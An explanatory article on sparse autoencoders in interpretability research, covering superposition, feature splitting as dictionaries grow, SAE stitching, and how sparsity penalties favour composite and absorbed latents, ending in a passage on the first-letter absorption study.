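# Feature splitting and atomicity in sparse autoencoders, and whether simplicity pressure can remove splitting

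## What are sparse autoencoders, and what is an atomic feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a long list called the dictionary, and researchers hope that a person can say what each part stands for. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internals. They have a well-known defect called feature splitting. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a broad part tends to split into several narrower ones, and many of those look like compounds of simpler parts. So it is unclear whether the parts are units of the network's own computation or by-products of the chosen dictionary size.

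### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much SAE research, this vector has 768 entries, so it is a point in 768-dimensional space.

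Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes single neurons, the obvious place to look for meaning, hard to interpret. Neurons sit in the MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that did much to popularise SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened the case against neurons by finding that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do. This finding helps little with the residual stream, which has no neurons and where no operation singles out the individual axes.

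The usual alternative is to look for directions. On this view a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model itself represents, corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, and the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. The linear representation hypothesis is that activations have this form. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

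A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model surely distinguishes more than 768 things. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains geometrically why this can work. If every pair of directions may overlap by some small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

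Interference causes little error when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two independent on-off features. The ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can read them back, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovering the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second. The scheme fails only when both features are on at once, because they then cancel. If each is on for 1% of inputs, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

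Three features can also share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Any one of them can be recovered exactly when it is active alone, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, the same result as when none is active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored all five when they were sparse enough, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two perpendicular features do not overlap and so are not in superposition, but if they are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons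 respond to both features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model stores its features in superposition, finding them means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter vector. This problem generally has no unique solution, but recovery becomes feasible if only a few strengths are nonzero on any one input, and SAEs rely on this sparsity.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and produces a list $f(x)$ of $m$ activations, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

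$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are vectors, all learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets most of the list to zero. Each of the $m$ positions in the list is a latent, and $m$ is called the dictionary size, or width. A latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore an offset plus a weighted sum of decoder directions. This is the same form as the equation for features above, so a trained SAE is a guess at what the features are.

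Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion of them, in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalises activity in the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, a wide enough autoencoder could copy its input, and training would not favour interpretable latents. Some designs add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

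Researchers want $S$ to measure L0, the number of latents active on an input, which they usually report as an average. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on GPT-2 Small whose L0 was about 42, so fewer than one latent in a thousand fires on a typical token. But a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. There are several ways round this:

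- The L1 penalty replaces the count with the sum of the activations, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. The decoder directions then need a fixed length of one, since otherwise training could divide every activation by ten, multiply every direction by ten, and cut the penalty tenfold with no gain in sparsity. L1 also shrinks what it keeps. For a single latent whose correct activation is $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too small.
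- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It avoids the shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly, at the cost of spending the same budget on every input.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. Some inputs in their GPT-2 experiments used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold takes the place of the batch, so that one input's latents do not depend on its neighbours.

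Some sparse decomposition algorithms are stronger than an SAE's one-layer encoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because a stronger one might recover structure that is present in the activations but that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is less likely to do this because it resembles the model's own MLP layers.

To compare two latents, whether from one SAE or from two SAEs trained on the same activations, researchers mostly use the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

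$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.15 of zero, so a value such as 0.7 is a strong sign that two latents are related. The measure compares what latents write, not when they fire, but latents tend to be similar in both. In a pair of GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that above a cosine of 0.5, the similarity of decoder directions predicted the similarity of activations well (R² = 0.87).

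### Latents are not features, and monosemantic is not atomic

Much of the literature calls the learned units of an SAE "features", but this assumes that they match what the model represents, which is the question at issue. A latent is one of these units, whereas a feature is something the model represents. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activity predicts a concept and that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A latent may match a feature, part of one, several at once, or nothing much. Good scores on the usual tests do not establish which. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

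Researchers call a latent monosemantic if it responds to a single coherent concept, but a monosemantic latent may not be atomic. Imagine a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", and a latent that fires on red triangles and nothing else. The latent is monosemantic, and anyone who looked through the inputs that activate it would quickly describe it correctly. It is not atomic, because it decomposes into red and triangle, which the model represents separately and which also occur without each other.

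A polysemantic neuron responds to either of two unrelated things, such as citations or Korean text, while the red-triangle latent represents red and triangle together. Reading the activating examples reveals the first kind of mixture because the examples have nothing in common, but it doesn't reveal the second because they are all red triangles. Comparing the latent's direction with the directions for red and triangle gives a better hint. If those two directions are perpendicular, a latent that points halfway between them has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

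The hint is not a definition, though. Any vector is a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways, so the mere fact that a decoder direction decomposes shows nothing. "Red triangle" counts as a compound because its components are features in their own right, and deciding that takes some further standard. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supply a precise one for features that occupy more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its space separates it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

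- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place name might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of them lower-dimensional. Their example is breed of dog, with a separate axis for each breed.

A feature that no rotation and shift can separate in this way is irreducible. Engels and colleagues found good candidates in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, where the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Neither axis of the circle is meaningful on its own, so an atomic feature doesn't have to be a single direction. This is awkward for SAEs because each latent has only one direction.

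Their definition applies to the plane spanned by red and triangle, which is reducible if colour and shape vary independently. It does not help with the red-triangle latent alone, because a line has no lower-dimensional parts and so automatically counts as irreducible. For single latents, researchers use a looser test of whether a few simpler, interpretable directions add up to something close to the latent's own direction. One of the main disputes about SAEs is how much this test can establish.

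### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is *unique*, with no alternative versions; *complete*, with no feature left out; and made up of *atomic* units. They are uncertain whether any such set exists. Bricken and colleagues had earlier thought it natural that interpretable directions should be built from some "basic set", though they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

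Researchers can do many jobs without canonical units. A latent that fires reliably on insecure code is useful for monitoring whether or not it has parts. Researchers need canonical units when they make claims about everything a model does. Elhage and colleagues explain how such claims could help with safety. Someone who could list every feature in a model could start to argue that certain mechanisms are absent from it, and could look for problems that nobody had thought to test for. For deception, they have in mind the claim that no deception feature is involved in particular circuits, the chains of computation that produce particular behaviours. They do not expect to show that a model has no deception features at all, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception somehow.

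The word "all" in that claim is justified only if the three properties hold. If the list is incomplete, the dangerous feature may be the missing one. If it is not unique, another training run may support a different verdict. If its members are not atomic, deception might not have its own latent and might instead be split across latents for deception in emails, in business negotiations and in spy novels. A researcher who found and ruled out two of these would have ruled out very little.

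The SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, which doesn't require the latents to be atomic. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each possible vector its own latent, but would reveal no structure. At ordinary sizes, the loss still favors combined latents, because one latent for "red triangle" means fewer active latents than separate ones for "red" and "triangle". *C²R* (2026) proves a version of this for a model with two latents, under both L1 and TopK.

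But the number of active latents is only one measure of a description's simplicity. It doesn't measure the size of the dictionary or how much its entries repeat one another. Some training rules now penalize such things too. For example, *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that decompose easily. If a sparsity penalty produces latents that are not atomic, can a different simplicity pressure produce latents that are?

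## What happens to features as the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size because the loss does not determine it, and their choice changes what the latents represent. Bricken and colleagues studied this effect in a deliberately simple language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of many widths on the activations of those neurons, and most of their results on splitting come from three SAEs, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

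### From one latent to many

Their most detailed example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest SAE had one latent for it, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The middle SAE had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the largest had many more.

One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token almost never follows another. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fires on base64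 that encodes ordinary readable text (ASCII), and only its top examples contained stretches that decode to such text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, and nothing in the 512-latent SAE had suggested it.

Split latents can also differ in their effect on the model's predictions. In the smallest SAE, one latent fires mostly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest SAE has separate latents for different branches of the subject. Its machine learning latent promotes "dataset" and "classifier", its abstract algebra latent promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and its latent for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

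Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. Many latents in the smaller dictionaries fired only on a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and on every occurrence of it. A model doesn't need MLP neurons for this, because simple statistics of token pairs already give what tends to follow "P". In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. They concluded that the model had never had a general "P" feature and that the small SAE had lumped many specific ones together. If they are right, the broad "P" latent is an artefact, and splitting does not always break up a real feature.

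To trace which latents came from which, Bricken and colleagues needed a similarity measure that would give a parent and child a high score even when the child was much smaller. Ordinary activation similarity does this poorly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised split in which several children share the parent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. A child's activation similarity to the parent is then the square root of its share of the parent's energy (its mean squared activation), so with eleven equal children it is only 0.30. Bricken and colleagues instead compared two latents only on tokens where one of them fires, then only on tokens where the other fires, and kept the higher score. In the idealised split, this score is 1 for a child of any size.

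Latents were linked if they scored above about 0.4. Among the latents for technical writing, those from one dictionary both split and merged to form those of the next, so a fine latent could have several parents. If larger dictionaries only subdivided what smaller ones had found, each fine latent would have one parent and the links would form a tree.

### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of fine-grained "true features". On their account, these features form clusters that point in similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which would predict a space and then a capital letter. An SAE with too few latents to represent each feature separately represents the cluster with fewer, less specific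 latents.

If this conjecture is right, splitting is fairly harmless, because a small dictionary is a summary of a large one and the choice of width matters less. Splitting should also end once every true feature has its own latent.

Three dictionaries cannot show what happens as dictionaries keep growing, and later toy experiments gave mixed results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on small networks that had learned three simple logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known bound. As the dictionaries grew from half to sixteen times the network's hidden width, the measured number of features levelled off under a moderate L1 penalty but kept rising under a weak one. The number of features can therefore stop rising, but whether it does depends on the penalty as well as the network.

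The conjecture is harder to defend for features that are not single directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers a feature whose values form a circle, like the days of the week. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents each "tiled" the circle, with every latent firing on its own arc, and the larger ones reached a slightly lower loss. An arc can always be divided further, so there is no obvious finest set for an unlimited dictionary to learn. A large SAE might also use latents to represent ever finer arcs instead of rarer features.

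### Finer latents and new ones

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, and still found splitting. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven.

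But the larger SAEs also had latents that did not seem to have split from any latent in a smaller SAE. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to them.

Templeton and colleagues then asked which concepts get a latent of their own. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had Claude describe each latent, and had a person judge whether any description singled out the concept. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The same held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

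An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a cut-off slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of live latents, meaning those that still fire. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were alive, so its cut-off was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents. The rule is a correlation across three SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's training data or the one in the model's, because the two were so similar.

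Even the largest dictionary had clear gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They point out that a combination of latents can represent something that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The SAE may therefore be able to represent many more boroughs than the 60% that have their own latent.

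A broad latent in a small SAE does not always have a recognisable counterpart in a larger one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader compared the published lists of safety-related latents and found counterparts in the largest SAE for only 7 of the 22 from the smallest, though the lists were probably not exhaustive.

### SAE stitching

A larger dictionary, then, seems both to subdivide old latents and to add new ones, and a list of examples cannot show how much of each it does. Bussmann and Leask devised a way to measure this, which they call SAE stitching, and Leask and colleagues later developed it further. It relies on the fact that an SAE's reconstruction is a plain sum. Two SAEs trained at the same point in a model write into the same space, so a researcher can lift a latent out of one and add it to the other, with its encoder row and decoder direction unchanged:

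$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $L$ is the set taken from the larger one. The offset $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets, which are almost identical.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They doubled the width each time and kept the same L1 penalty throughout:

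| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling cuts the error by 18% and the last by less than 6%, while L0 barely changes after the first few rows. Shi and colleagues describe two published curves of error against width, both of which flatten out above zero. For SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the fitted share of variance left unexplained at width $m$ is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$. This is about 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million, with a floor of 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation that nobody has proved to be a limit, but increasing width alone clearly closes the gap slowly.

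Stitching begins by adding the latents of a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and recording whether the reconstruction error falls or rises. A fall suggests that the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise suggests that it duplicates information already there. For example, the 768-latent and 1,536-latent SAEs each have a latent for the word "with", and the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so including both makes the reconstruction overshoot.

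Leask and colleagues classified each latent in the larger SAE by its highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one, because testing every combination of latents would take far too long. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents below about 0.7 mostly lowered the error and latents above it mostly raised it. The researchers call those below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest, and the other 879 were reconstruction latents. Since the smallest SAE has only 768 latents, some of those 879 must share a closest match.

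One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The most similar latents in the smallest SAE concern suggesting or reporting, certainty ("surely", "no doubt"), and protection, and their cosine similarities to it are between 0.30 and 0.35. On tokens where the novel latent fires, the smallest SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the SAE that has the latent. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) reports that adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the reduction from doubling the dictionary size.

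Differences between training runs alone do not explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Between the 768-latent and 1,536-latent SAEs, the figure is 57%.

**Swapping groups.** Reconstruction latents can be added to the smaller SAE only if the latents they duplicate are removed. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine exceeded the threshold, and then swapped each connected group as a whole. In the simplest case, two narrower children replace one broad latent. These swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE described the same material with fewer active latents at a time. The effect on error is less clear. Most individual swaps raised it, yet Leask and colleagues report that the swapping phase lowered it on average, which is possible if a minority of swaps reduced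 it by a large amount.

Adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest gave a smooth transition from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one, one doubling at a time. The procedure also worked between SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7. Bussmann and Leask got similar results with two SAEs on a third model, Pythia-410M.

Together, these experiments make a good case that small SAEs miss information and that large ones use part of their extra width to encode old information more sparsely. Bussmann and Leask illustrated the second point by leaving the swaps out. They kept adding novel latents from larger and larger SAEs, retrained the decoder, and ended up with a "Frankenstein" SAE of about 40,000 latents that had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, SAEs stitched together this way had a much higher L0. One with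 10,485 latents had about 110 active at a time, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE. They acknowledge that an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error and a higher L0, so the stitched SAE is not clearly better.

### What a cosine threshold cannot establish

The 0.7 threshold is a rule of thumb, and Bussmann and Leask call their choice somewhat arbitrary. It works much better on one side than on the other:

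| Effect of adding the latent to the 768-latent SAE | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

About 96% of the novel latents lower the error, as expected, but so do 32% of the reconstruction latents. Some of those may carry new information despite resembling an old latent. Others may help only because the L1 penalty makes reconstructions too small, which some duplication can offset. The appropriate threshold also differs between models (it was 0.4 in Gemma), so the share of novel latents can't be compared across them.

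Geometry causes a further problem, because a latent can fall below the threshold without being new. Suppose that a parent's direction is exactly the average of its $k$ children's directions, and that every two children have cosine similarity $c$. Each child's similarity to the parent is then

$$\cos(\text{child}, \text{parent}) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}$$

With $c = 0.4$, two children each score 0.84 and count as reconstruction latents. Eleven children, as in the San Francisco example, each score 0.67 and count as novel, although they are related to their parent in the same way. Real splits can resemble this model. In their smallest SAE, Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent whose direction was near the average of the latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The more children a latent splits into, the more likely the threshold is to misclassify them as novel.

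Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when both latents belong to an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. For example, if a feature has one direction and a varying strength, one latent could handle strengths up to 2 and another everything above 2. Their directions would be identical, but they would never fire together. Conversely, if two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, two latents can have identical activations and a decoder cosine of zero.

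Latents with similar directions can even have opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two latents that share a large component and differ only in the sign of a small one. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, their cosine is 0.98. But if later layers ignore the large component and respond to the small one, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. This constructed example shows that a cosine of 0.98 doesn't prove two latents play the same role in the model, although latents with similar directions did tend to fire alike in the GPT-2 SAEs.

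The threshold also doesn't separate splitting from composition. Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents with high similarity to several latents in the smaller SAE, and suspected that these were compounds, such as "blue square" built from "blue" and "square". If the two parts are perpendicular and equally weighted, the compound has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. Adding a third such part, as in "large blue square", lowers the similarity to 0.58, so the compound counts as novel even if the smaller SAE has a latent for every part.

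## Why does a sparsity penalty favour split and composite features?

Compound latents such as "blue square" make an SAE's code sparser. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes, where every input is one coloured shape. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so two latents fire on every input. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one fires. Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly if colour and shape always have the same relative strength. The nine-latent code has half the L0, so the sparsity penalty favours it, although none of its latents is atomic.

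The composite code also needs a longer dictionary, but the SAE loss does not penalise dictionary size, as a measure based on description length would. The difference is only three latents here, but with ten colours and ten shapes, the atomic code would need 20 latents and the composite code 100. A narrow SAE has no room for these composite latents, which helps explain why they become more common as researchers widen the dictionary.

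### What a combined latent saves

The same saving arises when an input contains a general (parent) feature and a more specific (child) one. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the perpendicular direction that the child adds. If the parent has strength 4 and the child's own component has strength 3, the input is $x = 4p + 3c$.

With separate latents for $p$ and $c$, the activations are 4 and 3, so L1 is 7 and L0 is 2. A single latent can instead point along $x$, with decoder direction $0.8p + 0.6c$. Its activation is the length of $x$, $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The reconstruction is identical, but L1 falls to 5 and L0 to 1.

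In geometric terms, L1 is the distance travelled from the origin to $x$ in steps along the decoder directions, and a straight line is shorter than two sides of a right-angled triangle. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, turn this into a general inequality. They let the child's latent take over a share $\alpha$ of the parent's strength $z_1$, while $z_2$ is the strength of the child's own component. The two activations become

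$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

and their sum is smaller than $z_1 + z_2$ for every $\alpha$ above zero. In the example, L1 is 7 at $\alpha = 0$, about 5.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 5 at $\alpha = 1$. L0 stays at 2 until $\alpha$ reaches 1. An L1 penalty therefore rewards every small step towards the combined latent, whereas a TopK rule rewards only the completed merger, which frees a place among the $k$ active latents for something else.

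The paper's equation 6, which defines the combined direction, has $\alpha$ reversed. By that equation, $\alpha = 0$ would make the child's latent identical to the parent's, but the text describes $\alpha = 0$ as the case with no sharing. The formulas above follow the paper's table of activations, which uses $\alpha$ correctly.

The inequality also assumes that the strengths of parent and child keep a fixed ratio, because a latent has only one decoder direction. A latent built for strengths of 4 and 3 leaves a squared error of 1.96 on an input with strengths of 3 and 4. Using that latent alone still gives a lower loss than using two separate latents when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ exceeds about 1. Varying strengths therefore weaken the pressure towards combined latents but don't necessarily remove it.

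Sparsity does not always favour the more specific latent, however. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ children of one parent that are all active at once, as when a passage mentions apples, bananas and pears. One shared "fruit" latent can replace all $k$ of them, at the cost of losing what is particular to each. If each child's particular component has size $r$ and each active latent costs $\lambda$, the shared latent is cheaper when

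$$\lambda > \frac{r^2 k}{k-1}$$

because it saves $k-1$ active latents and leaves a squared error of $kr^2$. In synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings that they tried. (They call this outcome "absorption", which usually means nearly the opposite.) The penalty favours whichever level of detail needs fewer active latents. That is the broad level when many narrow latents would fire together, and the compound level when a broad latent and a narrow one would.

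### Splitting, composition and absorption

These terms are easy to confuse because one latent can be involved in all three. Suppose that a small SAE has a latent for "red" that fires on every red shape:

- If a larger SAE has latents for red circles, red squares and red triangles instead, the red latent has *split*.
- The red-square latent is an example of *composition*, because it stands for two features that the network could represent separately. Composition describes what a latent represents, while splitting describes a change between two dictionaries.
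- If the larger SAE keeps its red latent, but that latent stays silent on red squares because the red-square latent supplies the redness, the red-square latent has *absorbed* part of the red one.

Absorption is the hardest of these to notice. Every example that activates the red latent is red, so a person reading the examples would label it "red" without noticing that red squares are missing.

Absorption also needs no extra latents when the features form a hierarchy. If red and square can each occur alone, an SAE that adds a red-square latent still needs the other two. But a Labrador is always a dog, so an SAE can replace a latent for "dog" and a latent for what is specific to Labradors with one for "dog, but not a Labrador" and one for "Labrador, including the dog feature". That is still two latents, but only one fires on each dog.

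Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the phenomenon, prove that it lowers the loss. Their parent and child features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are perpendicular and have strength 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has encoder row $f_1 - \delta f_2$, so the child's presence suppresses it, and the child's latent has decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so it restores the part of the parent that has gone missing. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 is

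$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

where the two $p$s are the probabilities of seeing both features and the parent alone. This falls as $\delta$ rises. If the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, full absorption cuts the average from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to be longer than one, which most L1 training forbids. If that length is fixed at one, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, and the average falls to 0.27 instead. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, but by roughly half as much.

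Absorption can be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four known features, one of which (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). When the parent's strength varied slightly from input to input, its latent acted as a weak correction when the child was present. It fired at 0.22 if the parent was at full strength and not at all if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone at full strength. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed clear absorption.

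Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general result that does not depend on how the data arose. In the best solution for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder, no latent fires only when a particular other latent is also firing. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore cannot both appear in the dictionary as full features, whatever the angle between them. Splitting and absorption both avoid this overlap by turning the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. On this account, absorption is a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

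Dorrell checked this prediction on an ordinary SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated the prediction on the web text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which shows that the test can fail. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. Finding no parent-child pairs in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the model lacks hierarchies, because the training objective would remove such pairs anyway.

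### The first-letter study

To measure how common absorption is in language models, which proofs and artificial data cannot show, Chanin and colleagues chose a task with a known answer for every token, naming its first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples (such as "tartan has the first letter: T") followed by an unsolved one, and recorded the residual stream at the unsolved word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations from 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a labelled property along one direction, so each probe gave them a reference direction for its letter.

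They then examined Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a range of L0 values at every layer. Google DeepMind trained these SAEs on Gemma 2. For each letter they took the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction, and usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents from the sparsest SAEs were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words, while latents from the densest SAEs caught most words but also fired on many wrong ones.

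One of the missed words was "short". In an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, and fires on "snake", "soggy" and "steam". It does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

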